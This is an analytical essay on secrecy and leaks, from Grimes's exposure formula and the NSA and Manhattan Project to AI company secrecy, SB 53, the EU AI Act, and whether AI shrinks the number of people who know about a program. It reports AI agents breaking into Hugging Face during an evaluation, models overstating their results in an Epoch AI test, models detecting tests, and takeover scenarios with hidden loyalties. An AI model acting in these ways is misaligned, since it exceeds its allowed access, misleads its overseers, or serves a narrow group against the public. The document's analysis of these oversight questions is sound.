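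Many of these checks depend on someone first revealing the secret, so the leak itself may be the real check. The political theorist Rahul Sagar comes close to this view in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), but finds it troubling. He argues that legislators and judges cannot properly police secrecy because they lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm a disclosure would do. As a result, the only people left to check it are often insiders who break the rules.

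Nobody elected these insiders, though, and a leaker also sees only part of the picture. A source who gives her name risks retaliation. If she stays anonymous, readers cannot tell whether she is exposing a crime or trying to win an internal dispute. In either case, she and an editor have made a decision that the law assigns to someone else. Sagar's position is uncomfortable but hard to avoid. He holds that leaking is the most effective check on secret power, and that almost nobody checks the power it gives to leakers and editors.

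In *The Leaky Leviathan*, David Pozen (2013) doubts that leakers are as independent as this suggests. Presidents constantly condemn leaks, but in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917 the government prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media. Pozen concludes that leaders tolerate leaks because leaks are useful to them.

Leaders often want to reveal something without admitting it. For example, unnamed officials described the CIA's secret drone strikes to reporters, which let the administration defend the strikes without formally acknowledging them. Pozen calls an authorized disclosure of this kind a "plant" and a partly authorized one a "pleak". If the government punished every unauthorized leak, everyone would know that an unpunished disclosure was a plant. Letting some unauthorized leaks go unpunished makes plants harder to identify.

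In *Creaky Leviathan* (2013), a reply to Pozen, Sagar doubts that leaders choose to tolerate leaks that damage them. Well-informed observers can usually work out whether a disclosure helped the White House, so leaving real leakers unpunished would do little to disguise the disclosures that did. He thinks the government holds back mainly because enforcement is difficult and unpopular. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign publishers, as Snowden did when he gave documents to the *Guardian*.

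Pozen's theory seems to explain the drone stories better, while Sagar's seems to better explain Snowden's leaks, for which the Justice Department charged him within weeks. If Pozen is right that leaders tolerate most leaks because the leaks help them, then most leaks are a weak check on those leaders. The government has the most reason to punish the leaks that do check leaders, and it has become more willing to do so. By Pozen's count, eight of the roughly twelve prosecutions came under Obama. The American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group, reported that the Trump administration was also promising to pursue leakers aggressively (ACS 2017).

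### How long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how likely a secret is to come out. He wanted to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives this formula for a secret that a constant number of people know:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

- L is the probability that the secret has come out by the end of the period.
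- t is the length of the period in years.
- N is the number of people who know.
- p is the probability that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident.
- exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718.

If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that they all keep it that year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this second figure as the average number of exposures per year and uses a standard formula for rare, independent events to find the chance of at least one exposure in t years.

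His main estimate of p is 0.00000409, or about 4 in a million per person per year. For 1,000 people over ten years:

1. (1 − p)^1,000 is about 0.9959, so the yearly rate is about 0.0041.
2. Over ten years this adds up to 0.041.
3. L is 1 − exp(−0.041), or about 4 percent.

For 100,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.336, which adds up to 3.36 over ten years, and L is about 97 percent.

A reader found a mistake in the original paper within three days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a fixed rate even when the number of people was changing. As a result, the chance that a secret had already come out fell in his graphs as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced t(1 − (1 − p)^N) with an integral that adds up the changing rate over time. When N is constant, the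 integral gives the original formula, so the two examples above still hold.

The corrected formula also still caps its yearly rate at 1, which is odd because it limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63 percent even if a billion people know the secret. The cap has little effect for small groups. For 100,000 people over ten years, the formula gives a 97 percent chance of exposure, while calculating it from the product of the yearly chances of silence gives 98 percent.

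The value of p is a much bigger problem. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out, assuming each had at least a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the time it was. The figure of 4 in a million comes from PRISM, an NSA program for collecting internet communications that Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes did not know how many people knew about it, so he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 knew, p would be 30 times as high, and a group of 1,000 would have a 68 percent chance of exposure in ten years instead of 4 percent.

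Grimes chose the large number deliberately, to be generous to the people keeping the secret. His highest estimate, about 60 times the lowest, comes from the FBI's forensic laboratory, where about 500 people worked and faulty methods came to light after six years. The range makes a large difference:

| People who know | Exposure within ten years, lowest p | Exposure within ten years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
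| 10 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 97% | over 99% |

The highest estimate may be too high for other secrets, because Grimes could study only secrets that had been exposed, not those still being kept.

The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that each person decides independently. But a prosecution can frighten a whole agency, and one person's disclosure can encourage others. Grimes used the same kind of model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which still assumes independent events.

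The model does not include exposure by outsiders. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* mentions the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, which stole files from an FBI office and gave them to the press. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing a large group with a small one than for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

### Fewer people, fewer objectors

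A leader who fears exposure can do little about the chance that any one member leaks (p) but can easily reduce the number of people who know (N). Grimes thinks that successful conspiracies succeed more because they are small than because their members are unusually discreet. Hathaway cites Goldsmith, who similarly attributes the rarity of Supreme Court leaks to the fact that only about 70 people have access to the Court's confidential information.

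Cutting a group from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the risk of a leak over ten years from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, using Grimes's lowest estimate of the chance that any one person leaks in a given year. It also removes 900 people who might have objected. The leader will probably keep the operators the program needs and remove people it can run without for years, such as a skeptical lawyer.

People who are likely to object may also be more likely to leak. In an invented example, a program has 990 operators, each with Grimes's lowest p, and ten lawyers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. The risk of exposure over ten years is about 13 percent with the lawyers and about 4 percent without them. Excluding the lawyers, who are 1 percent of the group, removes more than two-thirds of the risk, and it also excludes the people best able to say that the program is illegal.

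The early access list for the NSA program included hundreds of the agency's staff but very few Justice Department lawyers. The White House had reason to avoid legal objections as well as leaks. Either motive would have led to the same list, so the list alone cannot show which mattered more.

Keeping people out of a program can also lead to leaks. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that handled surveillance applications, said publicly in 2008 that he had been a source for the *New York Times* story. He did not have access to the program, but had noticed that some applications went through a special channel. This fits Pozen's suspicion that deep secrets encourage leaks. Letting a lawyer into a program adds one possible leaker, but everyone else may be less likely to leak if they believe someone independent has checked the program.

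### When many knew and nobody spoke

Perhaps 2,000 people knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project late in the war. Grimes's p is the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year. For a group of 2,000 over three years, his lowest p gives about a 2 percent chance of exposure, and his highest gives 69 percent. None of the people who knew told the American public before Hiroshima, which fits the low figure better.

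Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, is a harder test of the model. About 9,000 people worked for it near the end of the war, and the British public didn't learn what it had done until the 1970s. Even with the lowest p, the model gives roughly a two-in-three chance of exposure over 30 years. The silence suggests that p can be far lower among people who believe in the work and fear prosecution than it was at the FBI's laboratory. It doesn't disprove the model, because a one-in-three result is not rare and many staff knew only their own small task.

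Soviet intelligence learned about the Manhattan Project from Klaus Fuchs and others at Los Alamos, and about British codebreaking from John Cairncross at Bletchley Park. These leaks gave the public no control over either program, because they went to a foreign government that had no interest in informing voters.

Silence did not mean that everyone agreed. Rabinowitch, Szilard and Brewster disagreed but did not go to the public before Hiroshima, so a leader who counted only leaks would have missed their dissent.

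Persistent dissent inside an organization can still fail. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI's laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about the lab's unsound methods, according to Grimes. They ignored him, and the bureau changed course only after the problems became public. By then courts had convicted innocent people on the laboratory's evidence.

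The Tuskegee syphilis study, the remaining case in Grimes's model, was hardly secret. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had the disease, and it continued to withhold treatment after doctors learned in the 1940s that penicillin would cure it. Its researchers published results in medical journals, so many doctors could have known, but very few protested. Indifference and racism explain the study's long duration better than secrecy does, although Grimes counts the 25 years from 1947 as a successful cover-up.

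Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, complained to his superiors in the 1960s about its Tuskegee syphilis study. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. In 1972 Buxtun gave the story to a reporter, and the government ended the study within months.

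## What AI companies keep secret, and from whom, 2019–2026

Governments can imprison people who reveal classified programs. AI companies rely more on contracts, restricted access to their systems and employees' loyalty, although stealing their trade secrets is also a crime. The leading companies once published most of their research, partly because the scientists they wanted to hire expected to publish. They now keep much of it secret, for commercial and security reasons that outsiders can rarely tell apart.

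### From publication to "information tenting"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text it was given. The company published its method and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had used the published method to build their own version.

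In 2020 OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-3 but did not release its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI also left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, and Microsoft had been using the model in its Bing search engine for about five weeks without saying so.

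Other companies became more secretive too. In August 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company limited how many employees knew about each of its most valuable training improvements. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Meta and several Chinese companies, however, published the weights of some of their best models.

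OpenAI began restricting access to information by project, a practice known as "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Employees had to be "read in", the phrase the government uses for its own compartments, and some teams complained that this slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Both accounts come from one *Financial Times* report of July 2025, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). They are good evidence that tenting existed but less reliable on how strict it was.

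The tightening reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would do little to prevent that, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. It is a better defense against employees who might leak or steal research methods.

### Who might steal a model

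The security case for secrecy is strongest for weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring, and the company cannot get the copy back. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model. RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words (RAND 2024).

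RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff, planting job candidates and seizing the building by military force. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
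| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest insiders | Few people with access, tools that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone with access |

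In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of detailed requirements.

Reducing the number of people with access matters because attackers can bribe, threaten, deceive or impersonate each of them. RAND points out that a foreign spy need not admit to being one. A spy who meets an employee who thinks the company should be more open can pose as a campaigner for openness. For SL3, RAND suggests these limits:

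- 20 people who can copy the weights;
- 50 people who can work with them directly on an isolated network;
- 100 people who can run their own programs on them through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

A rough calculation shows why the number of approved researchers matters. RAND suggests that each one might take out one gigabyte of results a month. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle them all out. Fifty working together would need 20 months, and 500 would need two. RAND also warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, which would cut the time for 50 people to two months or less.

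Some experts told RAND that model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the "low tens", while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks better tools could ease the conflict by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

### Fewer copies need not mean less knowledge

A company can follow all of these limits without hiding what its model can do. Under SL3, millions of customers could still use a model whose weights only 20 employees can copy. The company could also share its safety test results with its whole staff, its board and government inspectors, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a test report.

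Some details should stay restricted, such as instructions for making a weapon or a list of unfixed software flaws. The company could remove those from a report and still say that the model had produced them.

A harder problem is that some ways of checking a model require access to its weights. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, gives users full access to the weights and so would break RAND's SL3 rules. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* links to the group's argument that outside evaluators need deeper access to models' internals, partly because models can sometimes detect tests. Protecting weights can therefore reduce the number of people who can independently check a company's claims. A company could give a few outside researchers supervised access, at some added risk of theft, and they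 could report their findings to a much larger group.

Weights are only one of five kinds of secret that AI companies keep, and the security case for hiding the others varies:

| What the company hides | Who loses control | Does security require hiding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Outside researchers who want to study or change the model | Usually, if the model is dangerous |
| Research methods | Staff on other teams, outside scientists | Sometimes |
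| Unreleased models | Regulators, the public, staff not on the project | Rarely, for their existence and general abilities |
| Instructions that shape a model's conduct | Users, and managers if staff change them without approval | Rarely |
| Use of computing power | Regulators, the public, the company's own safety staff | For locations and schedules, but not for broad totals |

### Research methods

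*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to research methods. It reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method can be harder to protect than weights because an engineer may be able to explain it in a few sentences. It can also help a rival build many models, but only if the rival has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

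Their main recommendation is to divide methods into compartments, with stricter separation at each level. In their example, the imaginary Dr. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how well a secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

- **With no compartments:** a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read.
- **Level 2:** her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary.
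- **Level 3:** the teams have codewords, ALPINE and SUMMIT, and separate secrecy agreements. An ALPINE researcher prepares a summary without the recipe itself, and a monitoring system logs the transfer.
- **Level 5:** Dr. Chen does not know who works on ALPINE. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her team on a storage device.

This closely resembles the rules that Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on for Chicago and Los Alamos in 1943, and it has some of the same drawbacks. If the summary omits something important, Dr. Chen may have no way to notice, just as the staff at Oak Ridge had none before Feynman's visit.

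Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it a benefit that compartments leave fewer people with complete knowledge of a company's most sensitive methods. This helps prevent theft, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that several harmless-looking projects add up to a dangerous one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which methods deserve this protection. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures worked and were expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. At level 2 they recommend protecting whistleblowers, but at level 4 they recommend marking each copy of a sensitive document so that the company can trace a leak to its source, which would expose a whistleblower as easily as a spy.

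### Unreleased models

In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that the company did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. As of December 2026, the leading companies still have stronger models than those they have released. Outsiders mostly learn what such a model can do when its developer decides to tell them.

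Internal deployment, a company's in-house use of its own models, can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face could not have asked for safeguards on a test it did not know about. In August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause and the company's new security rules. Some forecasters also expect companies to gain a great deal of power by using their best models internally.

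A company has some reason to hide an unreleased model. Announcing it would show rivals what is possible, as an open debate about the hydrogen bomb might have done, and show thieves what to look for. But this does not justify hiding the model's existence from a regulator who can keep a secret, and it is a weak reason to hide the model's general abilities from the company's own staff.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release, because it could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few outside customers and the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Glasswing members used the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a newer version, Mythos 5.2, alongside Claude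 Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

Mythos was not a secret. Anthropic published its test results, and the British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, so people who could not use it could still argue about whether Anthropic was right to restrict access. But Anthropic decided who could use the model, and there were no agreed public rules for choosing. A hospital that was left out could read about what Mythos did but could not use it to test its own systems. Its lack of control came from having no authority over access rather than from secrecy.

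The restriction probably gave defenders some useful time. The amount depends on how soon other developers build models with similar abilities, and AI companies have usually caught up with one another quickly.

### Instructions and computing power

Companies shape a model's conduct by training it on written principles and by giving it a system prompt, which is text it receives before each conversation. Users may not be able to see either one. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, instructed it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed another unauthorized change and started publishing Grok's prompts. If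 these explanations are right, employees could change Grok's instructions without their managers' approval and without users being told.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the main principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic's document covers its general-access models but not all of its specialized ones, so outsiders may not know what guides those it doesn't cover.

RAND says that keeping a passage at the start of a prompt private can make it harder for attackers to control what the model writes. But it considers this type of measure less reliable than most of its other measures, and a company could keep that passage private and publish the rest of the prompt.

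How a company uses its computing power gets less attention, although it shows the company's priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, citing people familiar with its work. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned that month and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise.

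Exact schedules and data center layouts could help a saboteur. Publishing the share of computing power a company devotes each year to training, customers, internal use and safety research would reveal much less, though rivals would probably still find the figures useful.

### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

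OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such a provision. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and released most former employees from them. In July, Anthropic said some of its past agreements had banned criticism, and that it would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns.

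The agreements had taken leverage away from people who knew OpenAI well. The company changed the agreements as soon as the public heard about them, without a new law or a court ruling. So their secrecy had probably helped OpenAI keep them in place, although the money at stake explains why so few people had challenged them.

Since 2016, federal law has protected these employees if they confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This does not cover talking to a reporter, and a dangerous model may not violate any law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers more generally, but it does not appear to have become law.

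### California's SB 53

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to address this problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have additional duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now.

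California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the National Law Review, the framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, but only when they make it available to others for use, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos seems to require a report, but a model that never leaves the company does not.

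Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office accepts these summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the law, the office may show them only to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from public records requests. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the governor, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

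A few state officials may therefore know about a risk that most legislators do not. They may not be able to do much about it, since the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. They are like a member of the Gang of Eight who dislikes a covert action, except that they have no vote on the company's budget. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

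Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- theft of or tampering with weights that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
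- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no injuries and limited damage, would seem to count only under the last of these.

SB 53 protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a violation of the act to the government. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people this includes. This narrower protection excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. An employee in one research compartment may also know too little about the others to have the "reasonable cause" that the law requires.

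The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is trivial for a large developer, although the whistleblower can also sue. Other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, lawmakers reduced the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million and let companies remove trade secrets from their published safety reports. A company that removes information must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

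The law's internal reporting channel may be more useful than its fines. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, send monthly updates to those who do, and inform the board every quarter. Bad news could then reach the board even if a manager wanted to hide it, as Elberfeld's superiors on the A-12 did. The board has the authority to act on what it learns, but the channel does not force it to.

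### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations.

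They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it, so the Commission can hear about a model before the public does. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had much more authority than California's emergency office. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

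It is less clear whether these duties cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes some purely internal uses, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. Apollo Research has published arguments for including internal deployment, along with possible exceptions and objections.

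Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not protect relatives, even though the Institute for Law & AI notes that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

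## Whether AI lets a secret program run with fewer people

SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower rules depend on people who know about a danger and report it, so they would do less good in a program with very few people. Several researchers think AI could make such programs possible. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A large secret program has always needed many workers. The Manhattan Project's contractors employed about 125,000 people at the peak.
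2. Managers could keep most workers ignorant, but some had to know the purpose, and each of those people could object, resign or talk.
3. AI systems can do a growing share of the work.
4. A program could therefore be very large while only a few people know what it does.

Perhaps 1 or 2 percent of Groves's workforce knew about the bomb. AI could shrink that group further, and it could also remove a drawback of compartmentalization. Feynman's machine operators at Los Alamos seem to have worked better once they knew what their numbers were for, so keeping workers ignorant protected the secret but made them less useful. A manager can explain a whole program to 10,000 AI agents without telling another person.

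The argument is strongest for programs that are mainly research, software and analysis. Building data centers and power plants still takes thousands of people, but, like the construction workers at Hanford, they don't need to know what the site is for.

### Power that outsiders might not notice

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to internal deployment. They expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. The company would use it to build a better model, which would build the next one, and so on.

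Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a calculation. Suppose better methods currently make AI training three times as efficient each year, and using AI as a researcher raises this to nine times. A threefold improvement would then take half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year, and a threefold improvement would take four months.

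Outsiders might not notice, because better software does not require new data centers or unusual orders for chips. Stix and colleagues worry that a company, or a few people inside it, could gain great economic and political power before any regulator reacted. Employees could do little about it if AI had taken over their work. AI systems have no bargaining power, and a company could train them not to strike.

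Stix and colleagues admit much of this is speculative, because companies publish little about how they use their own models. Outsiders have since learned somewhat more. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. Very advanced AI could weaken this check in several ways:

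- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into AI systems that other institutions then use.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

A hidden loyalty would be a very deep secret in Pozen's sense, because even the officials using the system would not know about it. Forethought stresses that all of this requires AI well beyond what existed in early 2025, including systems better than top human experts at the relevant tasks.

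The best-known fictional version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, an invented company, OpenBrain, uses its AI models to speed up its own research. The only people who know everything the newest model can do are the team that builds it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and some Chinese spies. By mid-2027, most of the human researchers can no longer contribute much.

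An insider then leaks evidence that the latest model is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The government and the company form an oversight committee of about ten people, who decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and build a safer system, which leaves the committee with enormous power. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, describes Kokotajlo's worry that a handful of superintelligent AI systems would effectively control everything, including what information people see.

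Even in this story, the committee exists only because a person with access talked to a newspaper. If AI had replaced that person a few months earlier, the decision might have been left to the company's executives.

### A shrinking access list

The table shows how an access list might shrink as AI takes over tasks. All of its numbers are invented.

| People on the access list | No AI | AI writes and tests code | AI does most of the research |
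|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 700 | 200 | 20 |
| Data and testing staff | 150 | 30 | 3 |
| Computer and security staff | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| Safety and legal reviewers | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Leaders | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **Total people** | **1,000** | **340** | **50** |
| AI agents | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Ninety-five percent fewer people know about the project, although it probably gets much more work done. By Grimes's lowest estimate of how often people leak, the chance of exposure over ten years falls from about 4 percent to 0.2 percent.

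Automation can explain why most of the researchers, engineers and testers leave. It does not explain why the number of safety and legal reviewers falls from 30 to 2, because 50,000 agents give reviewers more to check. The leaders have chosen to drop them, or to let AI review AI. To tell whether a real project's list shrank for efficiency or to avoid objections, an investigator could check whether reviewers were cut while the amount of work to review grew.

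The people who remain may have more leverage than before. If five of 700 researchers resign, the project can replace them, but if five of the last 20 do, it loses a quarter of the people directing its research. A very small group of Justice Department lawyers forced changes to the NSA program in March 2004. The remaining staff would keep this leverage only until AI could do their jobs too.

### How much of the work AI does now

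Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

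These figures measure the amount of code, not the number of jobs. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that confused the two. Engineers still set the goals and review the results, so they know what they are building.

Eight times as much code also doesn't mean eight times as much research:

- Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.
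- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from the code figures that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce. This assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.
- In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

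The last two can both be right, because a researcher who produces twice as much may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague's review. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, gives a more direct measure. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less certain than a count of lines of code. But the increase is so large that the estimate would have to be very wrong for there to have been no change.

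METR has tried to check such claims from outside. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR later got much more access to company data. It agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

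The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still in a better position than a legislator at a closed briefing, because it had its own experts and could say publicly that Anthropic had removed evidence.

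OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how large an AI workforce can already be. *Live Science* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, and many of the agents may have got nowhere. But OpenAI assembled several times as many workers as Los Alamos had, without the risk that any of them would tell a friend about the project.

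AI was much less successful in a test that the research group Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* in October. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

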